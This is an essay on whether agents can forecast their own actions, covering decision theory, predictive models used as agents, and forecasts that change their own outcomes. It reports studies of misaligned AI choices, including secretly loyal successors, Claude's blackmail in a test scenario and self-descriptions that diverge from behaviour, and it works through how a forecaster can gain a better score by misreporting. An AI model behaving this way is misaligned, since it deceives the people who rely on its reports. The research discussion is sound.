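Another worry is that an agent might treat its own forecast as a reason to act. Joyce considers it a fallacy to conclude that one should do something because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. Liu and Price ask why, since someone might do A precisely to prove their own prediction right. They call this reason "self-satisfied", but it isn't obviously absurd. They answer that such a person acts on the memory of having made a prediction, not on the credence itself. For an agent with a forecasting score to protect, like the footballer, that memory is enough of a motive to make the prediction come true, even if the agent's reasoning contains no error.

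### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about terminology. Joyce holds that a gradually strengthening intention includes a belief about what one will do, so agents have act credences throughout deliberation. For Ramsey and Levi, an intention isn't a belief because beliefs must be responsive to evidence, and an agent comes to believe "I will do A" only once the intention has formed. Both sides accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, the principle that deliberating agents may set aside the evidence about what they are likely to do.

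In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply to Hájek's complaint that credences would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. (DARC is his acronym for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They point out that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board shows nothing useful while its flaps are turning, and a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it has no settled figure while thinking over new evidence.

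Liu and Price trace the special feature of deliberation to what philosophers call transparency. People who want to know whether they believe it is raining normally consider the weather, not their own minds. Likewise, people who want to know what they are about to do normally consider what is worth doing. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, he can only take the second question as a repeat of the first. Asking whether he expects to order toast tomorrow is different, because his answer commits him to nothing.

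A digital assistant in the guest's pocket can still forecast his order from his past breakfasts. Liu and Price say that the assistant isn't part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision, but they don't mind if others use "agent" more broadly. They also allow an agent to keep a record of what it expected before it began to deliberate. Their version of the thesis is therefore much less restrictive for software than it sounds. If one component of a system made a choice and another forecast it from logs, they would not object to the forecast.

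### Decisions that are hard to carry out

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes the middle position that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. She thinks choosing a wine is too easy to show what is at stake, so she uses the marathon example instead, with herself as a runner who has kept only about 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions. Like Marušić and Schwenkler, she holds that a runner shouldn't treat the risk of giving up training like the risk of losing the lottery for places, because only the training is up to her.

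She thinks the odds of success should shape how people pursue a hard goal, but shouldn't settle whether they pursue it. A smoker who forgets how often people fail to quit may try to stop during a stressful month with no support, which makes failure more likely.

Vavova is less sure how to express this in probabilities. She suggests that an agent might set its own chance of failure below the statistical rate, because the matter is up to it, or might treat the statistics as weaker evidence than lottery odds. Neither suggestion helps a forecaster much. The 30 per cent record already consists of occasions when the outcome was up to the agent, so raising the figure for that reason would count the same fact twice. Vavova's advice about planning is sound, but a forecaster should keep to the 30 per cent.

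### Where act credences enter decision theory

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(A, S),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, and u(A, S) is how good the result is if the agent does A in that state. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. In the form that Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, uses, the value is

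U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K),

where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box has an evidential value of $900,000, against $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists take both, because the money is already in place and taking the clear box adds $1,000 whatever the closed one holds.

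Act credences enter the evidential formula because P(S | A) is usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A). Rabinowicz and Hájek both note that one can avoid this by taking conditional probabilities as basic. An agent can then know what would follow from an act without assigning the act a probability.

An agent's probabilities for its own acts enter the causal formula through P(K). If the agent's act is evidence about K, its probability for K depends on how likely it thinks each act is. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with credence q in taking only the closed box thinks that box is full with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). A higher q raises the value of both acts equally, so the ranking stays the same. Levi concludes from his thesis that such cases aren't proper decision problems, and that the theories worth keeping use only the probabilities of consequences given each option.

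### Death in Damascus

Sometimes the act credence changes the ranking. In an example that Rabinowicz takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man must go to one of two cities, and Death is waiting in the one it predicted he would choose. Suppose the cities are Aleppo and Damascus, the prediction is right 90 per cent of the time whichever he chooses, and survival is worth 10 and death 0.

If q is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, he should think Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The causal values are therefore

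- Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8q) = 9 − 8q
- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 1 + 8q

If he thinks he will probably go to Damascus (q = 0.1), Aleppo is worth 8.2 and Damascus 1.8. But once he notices that he prefers Aleppo, he has reason to expect to go there, which raises q. At q = 0.9 the values are swapped and he prefers Damascus. He is indifferent only at q = 0.5, where both are worth 5. Evidential decision theorists find no such instability, because choosing either city is equally bad news and each has a value of 1.

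Joyce argues that causal decision theory specifies how agents should evaluate acts at each moment, but doesn't require them to act before they have taken in all the relevant evidence, including evidence about what they are likely to do. He borrows a model from Brian Skyrms in which the agent keeps raising its credence in acts that are better than its current mixture of acts and lowering it in acts that are worse. One rule for these updates multiplies the credence in each act by the act's value and divides by the average value. Suppose a man is choosing between two cities, and q is his credence that he will go to one of them. If he starts at q = 0.2, he moves to about 0.42, then 0.48, and then settles at 0.5. At that point, Joyce says, he may rationally go to either city.

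This gives act credences a function, but it makes them doubtful as forecasts. Joyce says that they are predictions while deliberation continues, but in the final equilibrium they measure how strongly the agent is motivated to perform each act. They can also depend on how the agent revises its other beliefs. In a case from Andy Egan, someone can shoot a tyrant but may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Joyce calculates that the agent ends up with a 0.6 probability of shooting if it holds fixed what shooting indicates about the lesion, and 0.4 if it holds fixed how the lesion affects shooting. He prefers 0.4 but has no argument that rules out 0.6. Counting how many such people shoot would give an onlooker a better estimate of the frequency than either figure.

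### The five-and-ten problem

Being certain of one's own choice can do more damage than being unsure of it. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, illustrate this with a program that must take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. The program has access to its own code and searches for a proof of two statements, "if I take the five, I get x" and "if I take the ten, I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and takes the ten if it runs out of time.

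This looks safe, but in formal logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Let Z be the claim "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0." The program can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove Z. Then I will take the five, since 5 is more than 0.
2. I will then get 5, so the first half of Z is true. I won't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if Z is provable, Z is true.

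Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a formal system that can prove "if Z is provable, then Z is true" can also prove Z. So, given enough time, the program finds a proof of Z and takes the five. The program has made no logical mistake, but Z is true only because the proof led it not to take the ten.

Ramsey had noticed the feature of conditionals that causes this. In a passage Liu and Price quote, he says that "if I do p, q will result" can mean "either not-p or q", and that the agent has the power to make p true or false. The program makes "I take the ten" false, so on this reading any claim about what would result from taking the ten is true. A version with probabilities fails in a similar way, because if the agent is certain that it will take the five, the probability of getting 10 given that it takes the ten is 0 divided by 0 on the usual definition, which is undefined.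 These failures are a good reason to accept the weak thesis even if one rejects the strong one.

One remedy is to ask what would happen if something outside the program set its choice to "ten", which gives the right answer of 10. That is easy here, but harder when the world also contains copies or predictions of the program, because its designers must decide whether those change too. Another remedy is to have the program take the ten as soon as it proves that it won't. If its proofs are reliable, it can never find such a proof.

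A program with that rule resembles Bob, a character in the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?*. If Bob sees a forecast of 50 per cent or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if the forecast is lower, he does. A machine may predict Bob with 99 per cent accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions, but no forecast it shows him can favour what he actually does. If Bob makes the forecast himself, he can't both predict correctly and keep to his rule. The post concludes that even complete information won't always allow accurate prediction of a free agent. This claim is weaker than Levi's because it doesn't rule out most self-predictions.

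### What an agent can report before it has decided

All these writers can accept action-conditional forecasts in an ordinary case like the build. The agent can say that the build has a 0.95 chance of passing with the repair and 0.6 without it, and it doesn't need to predict which option it will choose. Even Levi, the strictest of these writers, bases his decision theory on forecasts of this kind. But the agent must calculate these forecasts by supposing that something outside it sets its action, or it may repeat the mistake in the five-and-ten problem.

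Death in Damascus is an exception. The man's chance of surviving if something sends him to Aleppo is 0.9 − 0.8q, where q is his credence that he will choose Aleppo, so he can't calculate it without that credence. He doesn't need q for his overall forecast, because he has a 0.1 chance of surviving whichever city he picks. Cases like this arise when somebody has already acted on a prediction of what the agent will do.

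The overall forecast for the build is disputed. Hájek would let the agent report 0.775. On the strong thesis it can't, but it can still say that the probability is between 0.6 and 0.95, since any mixture of the two acts falls in that range. Liu and Price would let a separate forecaster, or a record from before the agent started deliberating, supply the missing 0.5. The most useful report for a customer would include both action-conditional forecasts, the fact that the agent hasn't decided, and how often it has made such repairs in the past.

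The agent could also decide immediately and report 0.95 or 0.6. That would be fine if it was due to decide anyway. But if it decides early, or decides differently, so that it can report a firmer number, the request for a forecast has affected what happens to the build.

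## What goes wrong when a predictive model is used as an agent

A language model first learns to predict text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers turn it into an agent by having it continue a record of somebody's work and using software to carry out what it writes. If the record is an engineer's terminal session and the model continues it with a command that restarts the build, the software runs that command, so the model's prediction about the engineer becomes its own action.

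Even a perfect prediction can lead to a mistaken action, because the model may lack information the engineer had, may not follow through as the engineer would, and can't repeat the engineer's good luck. More data of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems.

### Taking a guess for evidence

Suppose an expert can see a hidden coin and calls it correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model learns from thousands of records that show the expert's call and whether it was right, but not the coin. When the model has to make the call itself, it picks heads or tails at random, because the expert called each about half the time. It then reads its own call, say heads, as the next line of the record. In the expert's records, a call of heads meant that the coin showed heads with probability

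P(heads | call heads) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99.

The model therefore assigns a probability of 0.99 to being right. The true probability is 0.5, because its call was independent of the coin.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this an auto-suggestive delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. The 0.99 is a correct forecast for the expert's calls, but the model wrongly applies it to its own. The model's call is an intervention, like pushing the barometer needle by hand, and P(heads | do(call heads)) is still 0.5.

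The error can compound over several steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, where the best machine pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If an imitator plays machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should cut those odds to a third (0.25/0.75), but a play followed by a loss still doubles them, so the imitator grows more confident in machine 3 each time it loses there. In two of three simulated runs, it settled on a bad machine. When the imitator treated its plays as interventions, only the wins and losses counted as evidence, and it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence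 by themselves, but the calculation shows why the imitator can settle on a bad machine.

Language models process their own output in much the same way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The text now states that Maxwell is the author. In the training data, people who wrote such statements had usually seen the paper, so the model assigns a higher probability to the name it made up.

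An agent that learned from engineers' logs could make a similar mistake. Engineers sometimes skip a slow test because a colleague has told them that the change is harmless, but the conversation isn't in the log. If the agent skips the test without having been told this, it may treat its own skipped test as evidence that the change is harmless and raise its forecast that the build will pass.

The problem disappears if the model can see everything the expert relied on, because the action then adds no information. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching for cases where the records leave something out. The learner makes its own choice, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what they would have done. The training penalises the learner for giving the expert's choice a low probability, but leaves the learner's own choice in the record. The learner gradually learns that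 its own past choices don't reveal what the expert knows. This method requires an expert to be available throughout training. Recorded demonstrations generally aren't enough, because the learner soon does something the demonstrator didn't, and the recording can't show what would have followed.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also learn this from the results of its own actions. If it calls the coin a thousand times, it will be right about 500 times, and training on those records will bring its forecast down to 0.5. Their experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed, and only the expert players in the training data knew them. A small model trained on these games was far too confident that it had opened the lock. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures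 labelled as failures. The gap between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. It opened the lock about as often as before (17.1 per cent of the time, up from 16.3). This is close to ideal for a forecaster, because the model learned what its actions lead to without gaining much power over the outcome.

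### Planning around someone else's next move

A model can also be wrong about what it will do later. A chess player should start a risky attack only if they will find the accurate moves needed to follow it up. A model that learned from weak players expects the follow-up moves to be weak, even if it would play them well itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

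A predictive model used as an agent can undervalue a good first move because the people it learned from usually followed that move with bad ones. In one example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever they pick afterwards, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from people who play at random, and its developers then have it imitate the games that won. Random players win with three diamonds in 1/8 of all games and with a heart start in 1/4 of them. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore began with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet it always wins when it starts with a diamond, because every winning game that began with a diamond continued with two more.

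If the developers then repeatedly collect the model's own games and train it to imitate the wins, the odds of a diamond start double with each round.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model imitating their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to the best possible policy if the original players sometimes tried every action. They also tested it on noughts and crosses, training a model on all 255,168 possible games and then retraining it twice on games it had played itself. When the model moved first against a random opponent, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. But their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to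 4.63. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it removes incoherence.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, later proved a similar result for a broad class of problems. Repeatedly imitating one's own successes leads to the best policy among the actions that the starting policy already takes, but never introduces new actions. Progress can also be extremely slow. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, considers two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If the model starts by choosing each half the time, one round of retraining raises its success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, and it needs about 230 rounds to choose the better option 99 per cent of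 the time.

Incoherence makes an agent's overall forecast wrong, because the agent predicts someone else's later behaviour instead of its own. In the padlock experiment, the model learned what to expect because it was retrained on its failures as well as its successes. The card-playing model was retrained only on wins, which taught it to win. A developer who wants accurate self-forecasts without a stronger drive towards outcomes would do better to retrain on both failures and successes.

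Douglas and colleagues also suggest deliberately leaving both errors in some systems, since an agent that is mistaken about its own powers is less able to carry out a long and dangerous plan. This is a poor safeguard for a forecasting agent because it works by making the agent's forecasts wrong.

### Mistaking luck for control

Imitating winners also assumes that they won because of what they did. In return conditioning, a model learns to predict a person's or program's action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The user then enters a high return and carries out the action the model predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, from 2021.

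Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another, a gamble, gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who received 5 had taken the gamble, so a model conditioned on a reward of 5 chooses the gamble every time. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, half that of the safe action. The model correctly predicts what people did before they received 5, but most people who took the gamble received nothing.

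Asking the model for a more modest payoff can fail too. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which a safe action always pays 1, while one of the gambles sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. In the data, a third of the players who received 1 had taken that gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

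Their remedy sorts the recorded games into groups, in such a way that knowing a game's group doesn't help anyone predict how the environment will respond to an action. Grouping games by the action taken would satisfy this, but grouping them by whether the player got lucky would not. Each game then gets the average return of its group as its label. In the example with payments of 1 and 5, every gamble gets the label 0.5, including the ones that paid 5, and every safe choice gets the label 1. Asking for the highest label now selects the safe action. Paster and colleagues compared the two methods on three games where the best possible average is 1:

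| Game | Ordinary return conditioning | Labels from group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, reached a similar solution. Their model conditions on a learned summary of the future, z, that may contain information about the agent's actions but not about chance events. Formally,

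MI(r; z | history, action) = 0 and MI(s′; z | history, action) = 0,

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state of the environment, and MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing reveals nothing about another. They prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind gets, on average, the return it expects, provided that the data match the environment.

One test by Yang and colleagues shows that the problem also occurs when the better option usually wins. In one version, the better of two options wins 90 per cent of the time, but whoever produced the data chose it only 10 per cent of the time. The worse option wins 10 per cent of the time and was chosen the other 90 per cent of the time. Both options therefore produced the same number of wins in the data, and a model asked for a win picks each of them half the time. Their proposed method learns to pick the better one.

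Ordinary return conditioning does work in some settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 proof by David Brandfonbrener and colleagues that it finds the best policy only under strict conditions. Chance must play almost no part, the data must cover expert play, and each return must correspond to a single best action. Russo has since shown that, in tasks that either succeed or fail, exactly copying the actions from successful attempts never lowers the success rate. But it can lower the average return, depending on how success is defined. Suppose success means receiving at least 5, and the starting policy picks the safe action and the gamble equally often. Copying the successes then means always gambling, which doubles the chance of receiving 5 from 0.05 to 0.1 but cuts the average return from 0.75 to 0.5.

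When a language model is only writing, choosing a token always has the same effect, which is to add that token to the text. Once tools, users or markets respond, the outcome also depends on chance. Chance would also affect training if developers chose examples by their forecasting scores. If an event has a probability of 0.6, an honest forecast of 0.6 can't get a perfect Brier score, but a reckless forecast of 1 gets one 60 per cent of the time. A model that copied only the forecasts with perfect scores would therefore learn to make reckless forecasts.

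### Building in what an action does

Another approach puts the correct meaning of an action into the software around the model. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested this on forward models, which predict the state that will follow an action. A planner used a forward model to simulate each available action three steps ahead. It rejected any action that the model predicted would have an unsafe result, and took no action if it had rejected them all.

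The wrapper began the simulation by having the model predict the next state as if nobody had acted. It then overwrote the variables that the action sets directly and let the model continue from there. If the action was closing a valve, for example, the wrapper set the valve to "closed" and the model had to predict only the consequences.

Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner with access to the true system and 1 matches a planner that assumes nothing will change. In systems with 10 variables, the wrapper lowered the score of a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) from 0.45 to 0.36, and that of a recurrent network from 0.49 to 0.38. A model that learned a separate mechanism for each variable scored 0.25 without needing the wrapper. In systems with 20 variables, the wrapper helped more, but the best wrapped model scored 0.53, compared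 with 0.41 for the model with separate mechanisms.

So models do misrepresent actions, and a simple rule corrects part of the error. But the systems were small and artificial, and Madapathi tested no language models and withdrew an earlier version's claim that safety had improved 36-fold. The actions in the training data were also random, so they didn't depend on a hidden fact like the expert's coin. We therefore don't yet know how much a wrapper of this kind would help against auto-suggestive delusion.

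### Acting as a form of predicting

These remedies rely on a distinction between predicting and acting, which a model can confuse. Active inference, a theory developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes both as parts of a single process of reducing prediction error. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and it can reduce an error either by revising the prediction or by changing the world to match it. In this account, a person raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes then move the arm to match the prediction.

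When the theory deals with planning, it uses two separate probability distributions. Q(o | plan) gives the outcomes the agent expects if it follows a plan, and P(o) gives the outcomes it prefers. The agent favours plans that bring the first close to the second, as measured by

Σ Q(o | plan) ln [Q(o | plan) / P(o)].

Under the full formula, the agent also prefers plans that give it clear information. Suppose the build agent's preference distribution assigns a pass a probability of 0.99. With the repair, the probability of a pass is 0.95 and the distance is about 0.04. Without it, the probability is 0.6 and the distance is about 1.18, so the agent makes the repair. If somebody asks for a forecast, the right answer is still 0.95, because the 0.99 only expresses how strongly the agent favours a pass. Douglas and colleagues note that active inference can be seen as equivalent to other methods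 that infer an action from a desired outcome.

The best-known objection to the theory is the dark-room problem. If the brain's purpose is to avoid surprise, an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there until it starves. Friston and others reply that surprise depends on what an animal expects, and that one that has evolved to expect food, warmth and movement would find a dark room very surprising. In the notation above, if lasting darkness has a preferred probability of 0.01, a plan that is certain to end in it has a distance of ln 100, or about 4.6.

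This answers the objection, but it uses "expect" in an unusual sense. After an hour in the dark, the animal can predict that the next minute will be dark too. It leaves because it needs food, and the theory describes that need as an expectation. This is mostly a matter of terminology as long as predictions and preferences have separate distributions. An agent that used a single distribution for both would report a forecast somewhere between what it thinks will happen and what it wants.

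The self-predictor view of language models, which appeared in 2026, has no separate distribution for preferences. In this view, a model has no underlying utility function. It works out which continuation best fits its situation, including its picture of itself, and then produces it. An action is a belief that is more likely to come true because the model holds it, such as "I will pick up the glass". A goal is a predicted outcome that depends on the model's actions, such as no longer being thirsty.

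Tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro support this view. The model often recognises that an ethical dilemma is artificial and sometimes behaves badly anyway. How often it behaves badly varies with whether it treats the dilemma as a puzzle or a trap. This would fit a model that does whatever suits the story it infers it is in, but it would also fit a model whose goal is to do what its testers expect.

The definition of a goal also has problems. Petra predicts that her flight to Paris will contribute to global warming, and this depends on her taking the flight, so the definition counts it as one of her goals. Yet if an athlete trains for an Olympic medal but doesn't expect to win one, the definition doesn't count winning as a goal. Proponents recognise the second problem and suggest that a long-term goal may be a persistent bias towards a belief, to which the other beliefs adjust, but in a forecaster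 such a bias would be wishful thinking.

If the self-predictor view is right, separating forecasts from control will be difficult, because a model's forecast of its own next action and its choice of that action are the same output. Researchers can test this view, because a model that acts by predicting what an AI like itself would do should behave differently after reading different things about AIs.

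### Training on text about how AIs behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI in the training data. Two of the models also trained on added documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

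| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that extended to scenarios they didn't cover, while the documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not. All four models then went through the same training as assistants. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The evidence for self-fulfilling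 good behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for self-fulfilling bad behaviour. The questions were multiple-choice, so they measured which action a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, and the models didn't carry out any actions.

Anthropic has reported similar effects. Training Claude on documents about its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, improved its alignment in tests that looked nothing like the documents, and so did training it on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others was more effective. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), the company traced Claude's blackmail attempts in a fictional office scenario to the science fiction in its training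 data.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that these effects can be fragile. The researchers trained models on documents about AIs that assign trading ships to routes. In some documents the AIs followed a charter of fair rules, and in others they maximised profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 worked examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. In tests where the approaches differed, a model trained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the worked examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 per cent.

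In conversation, that model still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as before, and it still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. This is hard to explain on a simple version of the self-predictor view, because the model's description of itself no longer matched its choices. Someone who holds the view could answer that a model makes different predictions in different contexts, such as chatting and assigning ships. That answer is reasonable, but it means a model's general statements about itself are weak evidence of what it will do on a particular task.

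Developers could use the same technique to give models examples of AIs that forecast an event honestly and then leave it alone. The results from Baines and colleagues suggest that the documents would have to show this behaviour, not just describe it. When the researchers replaced demonstrations of two of the charter's rules with general descriptions, the models followed those rules less often. Even a small share of later training that favoured interfering with events could undo the effect, and the model might still describe itself as an impartial forecaster.

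## Scoring forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecaster with no tools can still change an outcome if people react to its forecast. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments cause the default. Hospital forecasts can also cause or prevent the outcomes they predict. When a model gives a patient almost no chance of survival, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. When a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be back, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return.

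Performative predictions are forecasts whose publication changes the probability of what they forecast. The footballer had to throw a game to make a forecast come true, but here the forecaster can influence the outcome only through the forecast it reports.

### Whether a correct public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. People react to the forecast, so the forecaster adjusts it to allow for their reaction. They then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

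One approach is to look for a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the forecaster has published p. Such a forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, looked for the equivalent in a market where suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Herbert Simon did the same that year for election polls that sway voters. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both papers used a theorem from topology to prove that a correct public forecast exists if the quantity being forecast has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

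The proof for a single probability uses the difference f(p) − p. This difference can't be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero at some p from 0 to 1.

The proof doesn't show how to find the fixed point, and a forecaster who keeps adjusting may never reach it. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p. A forecaster who publishes 0.3 finds that the probability is now 0.7, publishes 0.7, finds it is now 0.3, and never gets any closer, although 0.5 would have been correct from the start. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misunderstood them to mean that repeated adjustment would eventually reach a correct forecast.

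The forecaster has to know f to go straight to the right number. Palacio-Vera points out that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later restated the 1954 result cautiously, saying that in most cases of self-defeating forecasts, at least one correct forecast exists "conceptually".

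Jumps are common in practice, because people often act when a forecast crosses a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many, so every possible forecast is wrong.

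Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can randomise to deal with forecasts that change their own outcome. Suppose the event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 0.5, and one point below any higher forecast. No single number is correct, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number barely above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel. Perdomo proves that learning to make forecasts like these is about as easy as ordinary statistical learning, however people react to them.

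Being right on average doesn't make the forecasts informative. Their expected Brier score is about 0.25, the worst any forecast can get in this example. A forecast of 0 or 1 gets 0.01.

### When a false report scores better

Suppose a company asks an AI system whether a software release will ship on time. Managers respond to a low forecast by moving people to other projects. Again with invented numbers, if the system publishes a forecast of p, the release ships on time with probability 0.2 + 0.5p. The fixed point is 0.4, because publishing that forecast makes the probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

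The expected Brier score is still the penalty for misreporting plus the event's own uncertainty, but now the report affects both:

(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Report | True probability after the report | Penalty for misreporting | Uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
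| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The honest report scores 0.24, and a report of 0 scores 0.20. The system knows that 0 is wrong, because the release will still ship on time a fifth of the time. It loses 0.04 by misreporting but gains 0.08 because the outcome has become easier to forecast. The company's chance of shipping on time has meanwhile halved. (Whether ordinary training would teach a model to do this is a separate question.)

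Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. For any strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues can construct a case with exactly one fixed point where some other report scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, a fixed point between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score when a smooth response function is drawn at random. This happens with the Brier score because the penalty for a small lie grows with the square of its size, while its effect on the outcome grows in direct proportion. A small enough lie in the right direction therefore improves the score, unless the honest forecast is exactly 0.5.

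To see how inaccurate the best-scoring forecasts might be, researchers simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes and found the forecast with the best Brier score in each. They measured the straight-line distance between the forecast and true probabilities, which can be at most about 1.41. The average distance was 0.10, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. Forecasts strongly affected outcomes in many of these worlds, so the errors should be smaller for an event that forecasts barely affect.

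### Better rules and audits

For yes-or-no questions, a better rule can nearly solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, one can design a proper scoring rule whose best report is as close as one likes to a fixed point. Their rules are exponential. One rule of this type awards

- e^(Kp) × (1 + K − Kp) points if the event happens
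- e^(Kp) × (1 − Kp) points if it doesn't

where K is a constant and more points are better. With K = 50, the best report about the release is 0.42, and the true probability is then 0.41.

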